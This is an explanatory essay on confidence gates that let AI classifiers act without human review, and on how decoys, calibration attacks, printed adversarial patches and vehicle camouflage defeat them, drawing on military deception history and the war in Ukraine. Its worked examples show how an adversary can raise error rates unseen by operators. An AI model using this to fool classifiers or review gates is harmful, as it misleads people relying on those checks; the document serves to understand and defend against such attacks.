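# Confidence gating of AI decisions against adversaries who use deception

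## How a confidence gate works and what it assumes

A confidence gate is a rule that determines which of an AI system's answers take effect without human review. The system gives each answer a confidence score, a number that estimates how likely the answer is to be right. If the score reaches a threshold, the system acts on the answer by itself; otherwise, the case goes to a person. Researchers have built such gates for medical imaging, robots and network defence, and they are obvious candidates for military systems that take in more images and signals than people can review.

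A confidence gate protects people only if the AI's confident answers are nearly always right. A deceptive adversary tries to make those answers wrong, for example by using decoys or altering the AI's inputs.

### From image to action

A neural network that classifies vehicles in drone images produces a number for each possible class, and a final step called the softmax turns those numbers into positive values that add up to one. The class with the largest value is the answer, and in the simplest design that value is also the confidence score. An output of 0.94 for "tank", 0.04 for "truck" and 0.02 for "car" gives the answer "tank" with a score of 0.94. If the threshold is 0.90, the system acts on that answer, perhaps by marking a tank on a map or pointing another sensor at it, but if the threshold is 0.95, it sends the image to an analyst.

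A gate can be written as a pair of functions, f and g. The classifier f gives the answer f(x) for an input x, and the selection function g(x) equals 1 when the score is at or above the threshold and 0 otherwise. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses this form with two scores, the softmax value and a measure of how much the output varies when random parts of the network are switched off.

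The choice of score often matters less than the threshold. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) compared seven scores on a model that recognises human activities from first-person video. With matched thresholds, the scores led to the same act-or-defer decision in roughly 98% or more of cases. But accepting only the most confident tenth of predictions cut the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%.

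Designers set the threshold on validation data, meaning cases with known answers that the model did not train on. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to do this. Designers can fix the error rate and accept as many cases as it allows, or fix the share of cases to accept and minimise the error rate. Gaus and colleagues assign penalties to errors and referrals, then minimise the expected total. In their tests, the best policy was to accept every case when the penalty for an error was low, and to refer many cases when it was twenty times the penalty for a referral.

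### Four measures

Coverage is the share of cases the gate lets the machine decide alone. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases.

coverage = accepted cases / all cases

selective risk = wrong accepted cases / accepted cases

Coverage is φ = E[g(x)] and selective risk is R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ, where E is the average over the population of cases, y is the true label, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if answers with higher scores are more often right, also lowers selective risk. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes a small image classifier that errs on about 5% of all its test images. When it sets aside the fifth it is least confident about, it errs on about 0.5% of the rest.

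A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among all answers with a score of 0.8, about 80% should be correct. Calibration depends on both the model and the cases it is applied to. The same vehicle classifier could be well calibrated on civilian traffic and badly calibrated on a depot full of dummy vehicles.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other. The two kinds are right and wrong answers for a gate, and familiar and unfamiliar inputs for a detector of unfamiliar inputs. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a lower value is worse than guessing.

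A classifier's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for ranking its answers. For example, if it is right 80% of the time and reports 0.8 for every answer, no threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers, so a gate cannot use the scores. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, makes the general point that rescaling scores cannot fix a bad ranking if it preserves their order. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, found the same in practice with retinal images, where the standard recalibration method did not improve the choice of which pixels to hand to a human.

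### From the reject option to a guaranteed error rate

Confidence gating goes back to Chow's 1957 work on pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, described an optimum rule for rejecting a case and related the error rate to the rejection rate. In the cost version of the rule, a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer 0 and a rejection c. If the best available answer has probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the machine should answer when p is at least 1 − c. If rejected cases go to a human and a review costs a twentieth of what an error costs, the threshold is 0.95.

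Chow's rule needs the true probabilities, which nobody knows outside textbook problems. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies the trade-off between risk and coverage when a machine must learn from a finite sample, under the name "selective classification". In the extreme case of zero error, the safe policy is to reject any case on which two rules that fit the training data disagree. With a finite set of candidate rules, the share of rejected cases shrinks as the sample grows. With an infinite set, even one as simple as all straight-line boundaries, the machine must reject every case for some populations.

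Geifman and El-Yaniv extended the approach to deep networks. Their algorithm sorts a labelled sample by score and searches for the threshold that accepts the most cases while keeping an upper bound on the true error rate under the user's target. It computes this bound at each threshold it tries, using the number of errors in the sample. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network without a gate misclassified about 6.5% of images. With a target of 1%, the gate accepted 78.6% of the test images, and the network misclassified 0.92% of those. On the much larger ImageNet collection, they could guarantee 2% error at almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses.

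Both guarantees hold with probability 99.9%, on one condition: the labelled sample and the future cases must be independent draws from the same population.

### Where gates work

A gate reserves experts' limited time for the cases that need it, and an operator can trade speed against error by adjusting a single setting. Rabanser adds that a gate suits work where one kind of mistake is far worse than another, such as missing a disease compared with ordering an unnecessary test.

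Confidence gates have worked well when errors are accidental. In Maganti's retinal study, the best combination of score and rule cut the error rate among accepted pixels by about 80% while sending a quarter of the pixels to a human. The scores still ranked errors well (AUROC above 0.83) on two other image collections, although the segmentation was worse there. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a small model imitating a stronger one in a video game. At a threshold of 0.9, the small model would act alone on 90.8% of game states and agree with its teacher on 98.4% of them, compared with 96.1% across all states. The 9.2% of states it would refer therefore contain more than 60% of all disagreements.

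Some damage to the input doesn't harm the ranking either. When Gaus and colleagues deleted half the frames from their videos, a threshold set on clean data still cut the error rate from 38.8% to 11.5%. But on a harder dataset, where the model was right less than half the time, the gate brought no improvement under the same damage. And when inputs belonged to classes absent from training, the scores identified them barely better than chance. So even without an adversary, a gate needs a competent model and familiar kinds of input.

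Militaries have long been interested in the reject option. *Handprinted Character Recognition*, a report for the US Air Force, describes how engineers tested a machine on 6,127 characters kept apart from the design set, then used that test to work out when the machine should decline to read a character. More recent examples are mostly prototypes and proposals. The research system in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines clarity, completeness and confidence into one score, and it proceeds alone when the score is above a threshold and calls in a person when it is below. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes that military AI agents continuously report calibrated confidence to their operators, and that procurement agencies test this arrangement with information an adversary has contaminated. As a civilian example, Galil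 and El-Yaniv cite lenders that approve the applicants their model is most confident will repay. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) counts AI agents that decide for themselves when to ask for human help as de facto gates.

### A thousand sightings and a hundred decoys

Suppose the vehicle classifier processes 1,000 sightings a day. The gate accepts 700, of which 7 are wrong, and sends 300 to analysts. Coverage is 70% and selective risk is 1%, as expected from the validation tests. The enemy then puts out 100 decoys that the classifier labels as tanks with confidence above the threshold, while everything else stays the same.

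| | Before | With 100 decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Sightings | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Accepted by the gate | 700 | 800 |
| Wrong among the accepted | 7 | 107 |
| Selective risk | 1.0% | 13.4% |
| Coverage | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| Sent to people | 300 | 300 |

The error rate has risen more than thirteenfold, but the operators cannot see this directly, because measuring selective risk requires the true labels. They can see that the review queue is the same length and that coverage has risen slightly, which a spell of clear weather could also cause. If anything, the system seems to be working better. The operators may well notice the 100 extra tanks on the map but take them as a sign of an enemy build-up, which is what the decoys are for. Military deception theorists call this M-deception, or misdirection, which makes the target more certain of one falsehood. Only a check on the accepted sightings, such as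 a random audit, would expose the errors.

It does not take a hundred decoys. Eight are enough to double the selective risk, to 15 wrong out of 708.

A stricter threshold can increase the selective risk. Suppose the operators raise it until the gate accepts only 400 of the original sightings, 2 of them wrong. Without the decoys, that would halve the selective risk to 0.5%. But if all 100 decoys also score above the new threshold, the gate accepts 500 sightings with 102 errors, and the selective risk is 20.4%, because the stricter threshold has removed real vehicles and kept the decoys.

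A good decoy looks like the tanks in the training images, so even a working classifier is likely to give it a high score. The gate's arithmetic is correct, but it rests on the false assumption that new sightings come from the same population as the validation sightings. Rain and dust can also make this assumption false, but they do not depend on the threshold, whereas an opponent acts after the threshold is set and can choose cases that pass it.

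Selective classification theory includes an adversary, but one who acts before training. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's model, the designer chooses a learning method, and an adversary who knows that choice picks the worst possible population of cases. The gate is then built from a training sample of that same population, so the sample is representative however difficult the cases are. In war, the opponent changes the population after the gate is built.

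### What the attacker knows and can change

An adversarial input is one that an opponent has chosen or altered to make a model make a mistake. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues and published by the US standards institute NIST, classifies such attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can see only its outputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a grey-box case in between and a "no-box" case with no direct access at all. Researchers mostly test defences against white-box attackers, since these mount the strongest attacks. An army that captures an intact drone might get close to white-box access, while one that can only watch which of its own vehicles draw fire has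 much less information. An attacker can also know the model without knowing its defences, a distinction that *Gradient Similarity* (2018) makes explicitly. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces.

Laboratory work also assumes a limit on how much the attacker can change an input, called the perturbation budget and usually written ε. If x is the original image and x̃ the altered one, the condition is ‖x̃ − x‖ < ε, where the bars stand for some measure of size, such as the largest change to any single pixel. This budget suits an attacker who tampers with a digital image, but it is of little use for describing an inflatable tank, which is a new object in the scene rather than a small change to an existing picture.

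An attacker can push the score in either direction. An over-confidence attack raises the score on wrong answers so that they pass the gate, and the 100 decoys have the same effect. An under-confidence attack lowers the score on right answers so that they are held back or flood the reviewers. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) attacked image classifiers in both directions, under white-box and black-box conditions, without changing any predicted label. Monitoring the model's accuracy would not reveal such an attack. Galil and El-Yaniv had already made this point about their own attack, which requires the attacker to know the true label of each input. They consider this requirement a weakness for large-scale use, but someone who plants decoys already knows the decoys' true labels.

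An under-confidence attack is easier to spot when used on its own. If the enemy disguises 200 of the correctly accepted vehicles just enough to drop their scores below the threshold, coverage falls from 70% to 50% and the queue grows from 300 to 500, which may be more than the analysts have time to review. If the enemy also uses an over-confidence attack, the effects on coverage can cancel out. With 100 decoys above the threshold and 30 real vehicles pushed below it, the gate accepts 770 of 1,100 sightings. Coverage is still 70%, but 107 of the accepted sightings, or 13.9%, are wrong.

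## How military deception makes its target certain and wrong

Decoys pass a confidence gate because the classifier is confident about them. Military planners have long tried to make enemy commanders just as confident in false beliefs, and there are enough historical cases to study how often they succeed. Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969) compiled more than a hundred cases of surprise and deception since 1914 and built a theory on them. *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore* (1980), a research paper for the CIA, reduced planners' experience to ten rules and compared them with an enlarged version of Whaley's data.

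### Ambiguity and misdirection

A-deception (the "A" stands for ambiguity) gives the defender more possibilities to consider. A defender who guesses among three equally likely landing beaches will be wrong 67% of the time, and one who guesses among nine will be wrong 89% of the time. Whaley points out that the attacker gains little for the extra work, because going from three beaches to nine at least triples the planning, false messages and dummy installations.

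M-deception, or misdirection, gives the target one false answer to believe. Whaley accepts that leaving an enemy uncertain is often enough for surprise, but the ultimate goal is to make him "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". An unsure commander keeps reserves back and sends out more scouts, while one who is sure commits his forces and has little reason to keep looking.

A confidence gate offers some protection against A-deception but none against M-deception. In A-deception, a vehicle might look half like a tank and half like a truck, so it gets a low score and goes to an analyst.

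In practice, planners combine misleading the enemy with leaving the enemy uncertain. Whaley considers offering a single false alternative the most elegant stratagem, but the enemy may miss it or misinterpret it. He therefore recommends adding a second, so that an enemy who isn't fooled by the first is at least left guessing.

Whaley also objected to intelligence analysts' habit of treating misleading reports as noise, the random clutter that hides true signals. An analyst who does this will attribute planted evidence to poor data quality.

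### Reinforcing what the target already believes

It is generally easier to strengthen a belief the target already holds than to replace it with another. *Deception Maxims* calls this Magruder's principle.

Suppose a commander thinks there is an 80% chance the enemy will land at beach A, which is odds of 4 to 1. He then receives a planted report that he considers three times as likely if A is the target as if it isn't. His odds rise to 12 to 1, or 92%. If he had started at 20%, the same report would have brought him only to 43%. To move him from 20% to 92%, the planted evidence would have to be sixteen times as strong.

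The standard example is the Allied invasion of Normandy in June 1944. Hitler and most of his senior officers expected the main landing in the Pas-de-Calais, where the crossing from England is shortest. The Allies knew this from reading encrypted German radio traffic. Their deception plan, FORTITUDE, supported the German expectation by inventing an army in south-east England, using dummy equipment, false radio messages and reports from German spies whom the British controlled. After the landings, the Allies pretended that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack was still to come.

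Whaley counts three understrength German divisions in Normandy facing the eight Allied divisions that arrived on the first day, while another 19 German divisions waited at the Pas-de-Calais for up to 66 days. He estimates that the whole deception involved perhaps 2,000 people, many part-time and none front-line combat troops. A second landing on the shortest route was a reasonable thing to fear, which made it a good false story but also means that some of the 19 divisions might have stayed without any deception.

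A decoy that resembles the tanks in a classifier's training data exploits that data, much as deception exploits a person's beliefs.

### Feedback

A deception planner needs to know whether the false message arrived and how the target interpreted it. Before Normandy, decrypted messages showed the Allies which parts of their story the Germans had accepted, so they could put more effort into those parts and drop the rest. Whaley finished his book before the British and American governments began to open their files on wartime deception, so he had to judge the plan mainly by its results.

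Deceptions can get credit for results they did not cause. Whaley credits COCKADE, a set of sham invasion preparations in 1943, with holding perhaps 30 German divisions in France and the Low Countries. He also credits deceptions about Norway with keeping 16 to 18 divisions there. *Deception Maxims* disputes both claims, treating COCKADE as a failure and reporting that nobody on the German side heard the false radio traffic about Norway.

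Whaley's figures give the doubters some support. His table of German deployments shows 18 divisions in Norway and Denmark in June 1944, but there were already 13 in June 1941, well before the deceptions he credits. Division counts can't show whether a deception worked or the enemy would have stayed anyway.

A deceiver may get feedback more easily from an automated system. An army can set out five types of decoy, watch which ones draw fire, and build more of the type that works. This gives it a slower form of the black-box access that laboratory attackers have to a classifier.

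### Conditioning

In February 1942 the German warships *Scharnhorst*, *Gneisenau* and *Prinz Eugen* escaped from Brest, in western France, to Germany through the English Channel. British coastal radar should have given early warning. In the preceding weeks, German stations had jammed the radar for a few minutes each morning, slightly longer each day. The operators got used to the interference and put it down to atmospheric conditions. When the ships came, the jamming looked like more of the same, and the ships were close to Dover before the British realised what was happening. The British were also slow to react because equipment failed on their patrol aircraft and their planners expected the ships to pass Dover at night, whereas they arrived around noon.

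The operators' mistake was a reasonable inference. Suppose an operator has seen thirty mornings with jamming and no ships. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from a short record, adds one to the number of times the event has happened and two to the number of trials, which gives a 1 in 32 chance that ships will appear on the next morning with jamming. The formula assumes that all the mornings are alike, but the Germans had arranged the thirty harmless ones so that the next would seem harmless too. An automatic monitor that continually updates its baseline from recent data would have made the same mistake. Whaley's counts of false alerts before surprise attacks fit this pattern, though they are small.

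Conditioning can be unintentional. Before invading Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Soviet Union announced a series of military exercises as cover for its troop movements. In *Deception*, a talk prepared for a 1972 military seminar, the American warning specialists Davis and Grabo recall that many analysts accepted the announcements more or less at face value. For years, every such announcement had been accurate. Even after the invasion, some reviews described the exercises as if they had taken place.

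Davis and Grabo argue that a government that lied constantly would have no credibility to use when it mattered, though they do not suggest that Moscow told the truth for years in order to lie once. Whaley makes much the same point about credibility at the BBC, which could slip false reports into its wartime news only very occasionally without losing its own. The channels with the best records are therefore the most valuable to a deceiver. A system that scores sources by past accuracy would have scored Soviet exercise announcements near 100% on the eve of the invasion.

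### How often deception has worked

The enlarged data set covers 232 engagements from 1914 to 1973.

| | Cases | Surprise followed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception used | 138 | 129 | 93% |
| No deception | 86 | 27 | 31% |
| Deception fitted the victim's preconceptions | 110 | 106 | 96% |
| Deception ran against them | 21 | 17 | 81% |

The top two rows account for 224 of the engagements. The bottom two divide up 131 of the 138 deceptions.

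The first comparison agrees with Whaley's smaller 1969 collection, in which 49 of 56 strategic deceptions and 25 of 28 tactical ones came with surprise. He defined deception by what the attacker intended and surprise by what the victim experienced, so the link between them isn't true by definition.

The data support Magruder's principle less strongly. Each of the bottom two rows contains only four failures, so coding a few cases differently would change the 81% considerably. Whoever judged whether each plan had matched the victim's beliefs also knew how the battle had ended. Deception usually succeeded even when it went against expectations, perhaps because planners only attempted this when they had unusually good means.

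All these percentages come from a convenience sample, meaning the cases that happened to be available, and Whaley acknowledged the limits of his own. His 1969 collection contains what he believed was a nearly complete list of strategic operations with surprise, deception or both, plus selected tactical examples and 53 operations with neither. The surprise rate without deception depends heavily on how many operations with neither he included. With 30 surprises without deception and 53 operations with neither, the rate is 36%. If he had included 530 instead of 53, it would have been about 5%, and deception would have looked even more effective.

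Other biases make deception look more effective. Whaley's rule was to look closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise, but he had no matching rule for battles without surprise. Deceptions that nobody noticed, like the Norwegian radio traffic, leave few traces in the victim's records. The data also include only cases that ended in battle, so they leave out operations that attackers called off after defenders saw through the ruse. Whaley says such counts cannot prove cause, since generals who use deception may be better generals.

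So 93% is too uncertain to use as the success rate of a future deception. The designer of a gate needs to know what share of confident judgements are wrong, and Whaley's data can't show that because they leave out all the days on which a commander was confident, right and not under attack.

Experience in deceiving others is weak protection against being deceived. Whaley found that deceivers nearly always succeeded, no matter how skilled their victims were at deception. The British, whom he considered the masters of deception in the Second World War, kept expecting a German invasion of England long after Hitler had given up the plan. By his estimate, this kept some 25 divisions at home for about 18 months.

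### Ten sets of enemy plans

In ten of Whaley's cases, one side obtained detailed documents about the other side's plans. Five sets were planted, and the recipients believed all of them. The other five were real plans that the enemy had lost, and the recipients dismissed all but one.

The victims accepted six sets of documents, five of them false. In the terms used for confidence gates, their coverage was 60% and their selective risk was 83%. If belief scores 1, disbelief scores 0 and ties count as half, their AUROC for telling genuine plans from false ones was 0.10, so they would have done better to reverse every judgement.

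This is probably because a forger writes for the enemy, and can include what the enemy expects and leave out what would seem odd. A real plan is not written to convince the enemy. It also looks like a trick when it turns up in a crashed aircraft or an officer's lost briefcase, so plausibility becomes a sign that a plan is false.

Ten cases is a small sample, and not all are independent. Two of the dismissed leaks, listed separately for Belgium and France, concern the same German offensive of 1940. The record may also leave out real plans that the victim believed and quietly used, because they might not have been counted as cases of surprise or deception. The pattern shows that a judge can rank evidence backwards when an opponent supplies half of it, but not how often this happens.

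### Kosovo: confident claims and later counts

Historians of the older battles have to reconstruct what commanders believed. For NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, there are official claims from the time and ground inspections from a few weeks later.

The pilots worked under something like a confidence gate. To protect civilians, the rules of engagement required them to identify a target positively before attacking it. They generally flew at medium altitude, often above cloud, to avoid low-level air defences. Yugoslav forces hid their vehicles in woods and villages and put out decoys. *Disjointed War*, a study by the research organisation RAND, compares three sets of figures for equipment hit in Kosovo.

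| | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO headquarters, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Ground team's data, published by *Newsweek* in 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The total in the third row is about one-fifteenth of the total in the first. The third row's figures come from a team of thirty specialists who visited almost all the sites named in mission reports.

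The gap includes more than hits on decoys. The Independent reported NATO's breakdown of 181 claimed strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. Inspectors found 26 wrecks and accepted another 67 strikes based on several sources. They removed 19 duplicates, could not confirm 60 strikes, and identified 9 as hits on decoys.

Removing the duplicates leaves 162 strikes. The pilots' error rate was somewhere between about 6%, if only the 9 known decoys were mistakes, and 84%, if only the 26 wrecks were real hits. NATO could not narrow that range much from this evidence alone, even with investigators on the ground within weeks.

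Most of the disagreement concerns the 67 strikes without a wreck. NATO accepted a strike if two sources supported it, and its list of sources included both mission reports and cockpit video, which can come from the same aircraft. Under Jones's lemma, deceiving a target becomes harder as it gains more channels of information, but this helps only if a decoy that fools one channel doesn't automatically fool the next.

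NATO explained the missing wrecks by saying that Yugoslav troops had quickly removed damaged vehicles. *Disjointed War* questions this explanation because the ground team found no drag marks, the Yugoslav army had few heavy transporters, and moving the vehicles would have exposed them to attack. Yugoslavia's declarations under an arms-control agreement showed its tank total falling only from 1,025 to 1,016 during the year, although it compiled those figures itself. The study concludes that the army probably suffered little damage beyond the wrecks left behind.

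The low count is best read as a minimum. *Newsweek* presented the low figures as a suppressed truth, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* replies that the team's task was to study how well the bombs had worked, and that NATO later combined the team's raw data with other findings.

*Attacking Fielded Forces* (Haun, 2019) adds a very small test. Haun flew 28 missions over Kosovo in an A-10 attack aircraft, and in 2010 he returned to six of his strike sites and questioned local people. Witnesses confirmed his reports wherever he had seen the target itself. At one site, they also said that the Yugoslavs or NATO's peacekeepers had towed damaged vehicles away, which gives NATO's explanation a little support.

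The exception was a strike on a long metal barn. The day before, a drone had spotted Yugoslav vehicles moving into a large building, and the pilots who attacked it reported secondary explosions. Haun began looking for similar buildings. He found one with heavy vehicle tracks running to it from freshly dug earthworks, and inferred that it held armour. The people he interviewed did not confirm this. He needed no planted clue to reach his conclusion, because he was already looking for such buildings after the recent success, and ordinary tracks in the mud were enough to convince him. Haun describes his evidence as anecdotal and biased, and unexploded bombs kept him away from the areas with the most decoys.

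He also warns against judging the campaign by the tank count. Air attack may keep tanks in hiding without destroying them, and the Yugoslav forces continued their ethnic cleansing in civilian cars. The count is still relevant to confident error, because officials announced precise figures for destroyed equipment within hours of the end of the bombing, and three months later NATO still could not confirm a third of its reported tank strikes.

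### Saving the best deception for the day that matters

All the evidence so far comes from past cases, and the political scientist Robert Axelrod gave a reason to distrust such records even when they are accurate. Many methods of deception lose their value once the enemy has seen them. A double agent who passes on one large lie, for example, may never be believed again. A rational deceiver will therefore hold such a method back in minor contests and save it for when the stakes are high, even at some risk of losing it before then.

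A simple version of the argument needs four quantities. Let *s* be the gain from using the means today and *V* the value of still having it tomorrow. Let *r* be the chance that it survives if the deceiver leaves it alone, and *q* the lower chance that it survives being used. Using it today is worth *s* + *qV*, and waiting is worth *rV*. The deceiver should use it only when

*s* > (*r* − *q*) *V*

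With *V* = 100, *r* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.20, the threshold is 75. In every contest worth less than 75, the target will see no sign of the deception, and its record of detecting tricks will look excellent.

Davis and Grabo had reached a similar view from their work on warnings of Soviet attack. They thought the Soviet Union was probably saving its best deception measures for when national survival was at stake, and that the West had yet to see more than a small part of them, if any. They called the deception before the invasion of Czechoslovakia elementary and cautioned against treating it as typical. Their claim is hard to test because, if it were true, the West would have little or no evidence of those measures.

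Whaley's finding that old tricks keep working limits this argument. In 1917 a British officer let the Ottoman army find a bag of false papers before the Third Battle of Gaza. The British used the same idea in 1943, with papers on a corpse, to mislead Germany about the invasion of Sicily, and a Roman author describes a version from about 340 BC. If a ruse is nearly as likely to survive being used as being saved, there is little reason to save it. Raising *q* to 0.90 in the example lowers the threshold from 75 to 5. Axelrod's reasoning is strongest for methods that stop working once exposed, such as exploiting a flaw in a particular classifier when the owner can retrain the model after the first incident. Inflatable tanks are probably more like the false papers, which kept working after the trick was known.

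A confidence score can therefore be perfectly calibrated on past cases and still be of little use in the case that matters most. A statistical rule of thumb is that if an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, its rate is probably below 3/*n*. After 3,000 accepted sightings without a successful decoy, this gives a rate below one in a thousand. But that estimate doesn't apply to an opponent who has been waiting for the right moment to use a decoy.

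An average over cases also doesn't account for how much each case matters. A gate might let through 1,000 decisions, of which 999 are worth one unit each and one is worth 999 units. If the machine gets all the small decisions right but an opponent deceives it on the large one, it loses half the total value with a selective risk of 0.1%, well within most targets.

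## Decoys and camouflage aimed at machine vision in current wars

Since 2023, Russian and Ukrainian forces have used tyres, paint, mannequins, wooden launchers and decoy drones against opponents who increasingly search for targets with AI. Tyres and paint make a real target look unfamiliar, so a classifier may miss it or give it a low score, while mannequins, wooden launchers and decoy drones imitate real targets and may score highly. Photographs and wreckage show that these objects exist, but their effect on AI is mostly inferred, because none of the field reports includes the score that a working classifier gave them.

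### Tyres and stripes

In 2023, images showed Russian military aircraft parked with tyres on their wings, and observers did not know why. The following year, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, offered an explanation, quoted by the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. She said many computer vision models struggle to recognise a plane with tyres on its wings. Moore was in a good position to know, but she did not describe a test or show that Russia intended to confuse such models.

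Striped Russian trucks appeared in June 2026, after Ukraine stepped up drone attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with labels. For a Russian truck, obvious cues would be forest-green paint and the letter Z. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, said the stripes push the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the model's training images. He said in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that a model may not recognise a striped truck.

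Both experts based their views on how detectors work, and neither reported a trial of the paint. It is also unclear how much the drones rely on AI. An operator of the Hornet, a US-made attack drone, reportedly chooses an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then flies into it unaided. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike.

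The effect of stripes on a confidence gate depends on how far they lower the detection score, because detection software normally discards very weak detections before they reach the gate. If the software discards scores below 0.30 and the gate lets the system act alone at 0.90 or above, the system would act alone on a plain truck that scores 0.95. A striped truck that scores 0.60 would go to an analyst, and Humphreys thinks a person can easily recognize a truck despite the paint. If the striped truck scores 0.20, the software would discard the detection before an analyst could see it.

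Suppose the system accepts 80 of 100 plain trucks, refers 15 and misses 5, and that stripes change these numbers to 10, 40 and 50. Coverage, the share of detected trucks that the system accepts, falls from 84% to 20%. Selective risk could stay at zero, because neither measure includes the missed trucks. The operators might conclude that there was less traffic on the road.

### Printed patches on a Jeep

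Stripes are a crude disguise. Researchers can also compute a pattern that disrupts a particular model. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, tested whether an army could use such patterns to hide a valuable vehicle.

The first test used a small image classifier that was right 73% of the time. An attacker with full knowledge of the model cut its accuracy to 8%, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data still cut it to 18%. Keeping these details secret gave little protection, at least when the attacker could change the digital image directly.

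The results were much weaker outdoors. The team filmed a Jeep from a drone and ran three detection models on the footage. Digital patches added to the footage reduced detection to nearly zero in all three. Printed patches on the real Jeep confused the models when the drone flew at about 100 feet (30 metres), but above that the camera could not resolve the pattern. The researchers estimate that patches would have to be at least as big as football fields to work against surveillance from much farther away.

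They also calculate that a patch that worked on 99% of video frames would still let the detector identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, based on one detection per 100 frames at 30 frames per second. But consecutive frames look alike, so the detections would probably come in clusters with longer gaps between them.

Simpler tricks sometimes reduced accuracy more. In a test on voice recordings, a speaker-identification model was right 82% of the time. A sophisticated attack reduced its accuracy to 70%, and lowering the recordings' sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair because the sophisticated attack was designed for speech transcription.

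Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. This conclusion is less reassuring about attack drones than about computed patches seen from high altitude, because an attack drone flies close enough to its target for the pattern to be visible. Stripes are also coarser than the patches and require no knowledge of the model.

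The study left decoys for future work. In its scenario, people review every positive detection, so a decoy would waste their time but not trigger an automatic response. A confidence gate removes that review for the detections with the highest scores.

### Repainting and retraining

Humphreys expects each paint scheme to work only briefly. Developers would need thousands of images of striped vehicles to retrain the model, and the Russians could then change the paint again. This may already be happening. RFE/RL reports a later image of a truck with black-and-white swirls. The Brave1 spokesman said that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting, but he gave no details.

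Retraining can work very well once developers know which deception to look for. Zhang and colleagues added simulated corner reflectors, metal shapes that bounce radar waves back to their source, to vehicles in radar images. The reflectors lowered a model's score for finding and naming vehicles from 57% to 32%, and retraining raised it back to 56%.

The length of the cycle matters as well. Let *d* be the time it takes to notice that a disguise is working, *t* the time to retrain and install the model, and *p* the time the other side then needs to repaint. The disguise works for this share of the time:

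(*d* + *t*) / (*d* + *t* + *p*)

If noticing the problem takes 10 days, retraining takes 7 and repainting takes 5, the disguise works 77% of the time. Cutting retraining to one day lowers this only to 69%, while cutting noticing to 2 days, with retraining still at 7, lowers it to 64%. If the painters have their next pattern ready, the repainting time *p* is close to zero and the trucks are disguised almost all the time.

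Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks and installing a software update takes hours. They say the time needed to notice an attack varies widely, because it depends on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts. Training images are probably not the main constraint. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence planned to train targeting models on 500,000 hours of drone video from the war in Ukraine. But if the software misses a truck, someone has to find it in the footage before it can become a training example.

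The formula assumes that every new pattern fools the retrained model. Developers might prevent this by training on many random paint schemes, so that the model learns to ignore paint. But this could lead to more mistakes about civilian vehicles. De Cubber says military detectors have to stay narrow, because a model trained on military buses should not pick out school buses. Civilian and military traffic share the roads where Ukrainian drones search for targets, and a detector that ignores paint has one less way to tell an army truck from a grain truck. If the model instead learns to associate stripes with military trucks, the Russians could paint stripes on scrap vehicles and use them as decoys.

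### Mannequins, launchers and wooden Patriots

In November 2026, the Telegram channel Exilenova+ published footage of mannequins in military gear at roadside positions in Russian-occupied territory. *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (Leonov, 2026) reports that the mannequins imitate the small mobile teams that protect Russian supply routes from drones. The channel's analysts said the decoys were "likely" meant to counter drones that find and attack targets by themselves.

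That motive is a guess, and others are plausible. In *Rosjanie wysłali na front manekiny w mundurach. Tak oszukują Ukrainę*, Górecki suggests that the mannequins could make Russian forces look larger or tempt attackers into revealing their positions, and mentions accounts of similar mannequins from 2024. Ukrainian drone operators had been attacking the real teams since at least May, so the mannequins would have been worth making even if no drone used AI.

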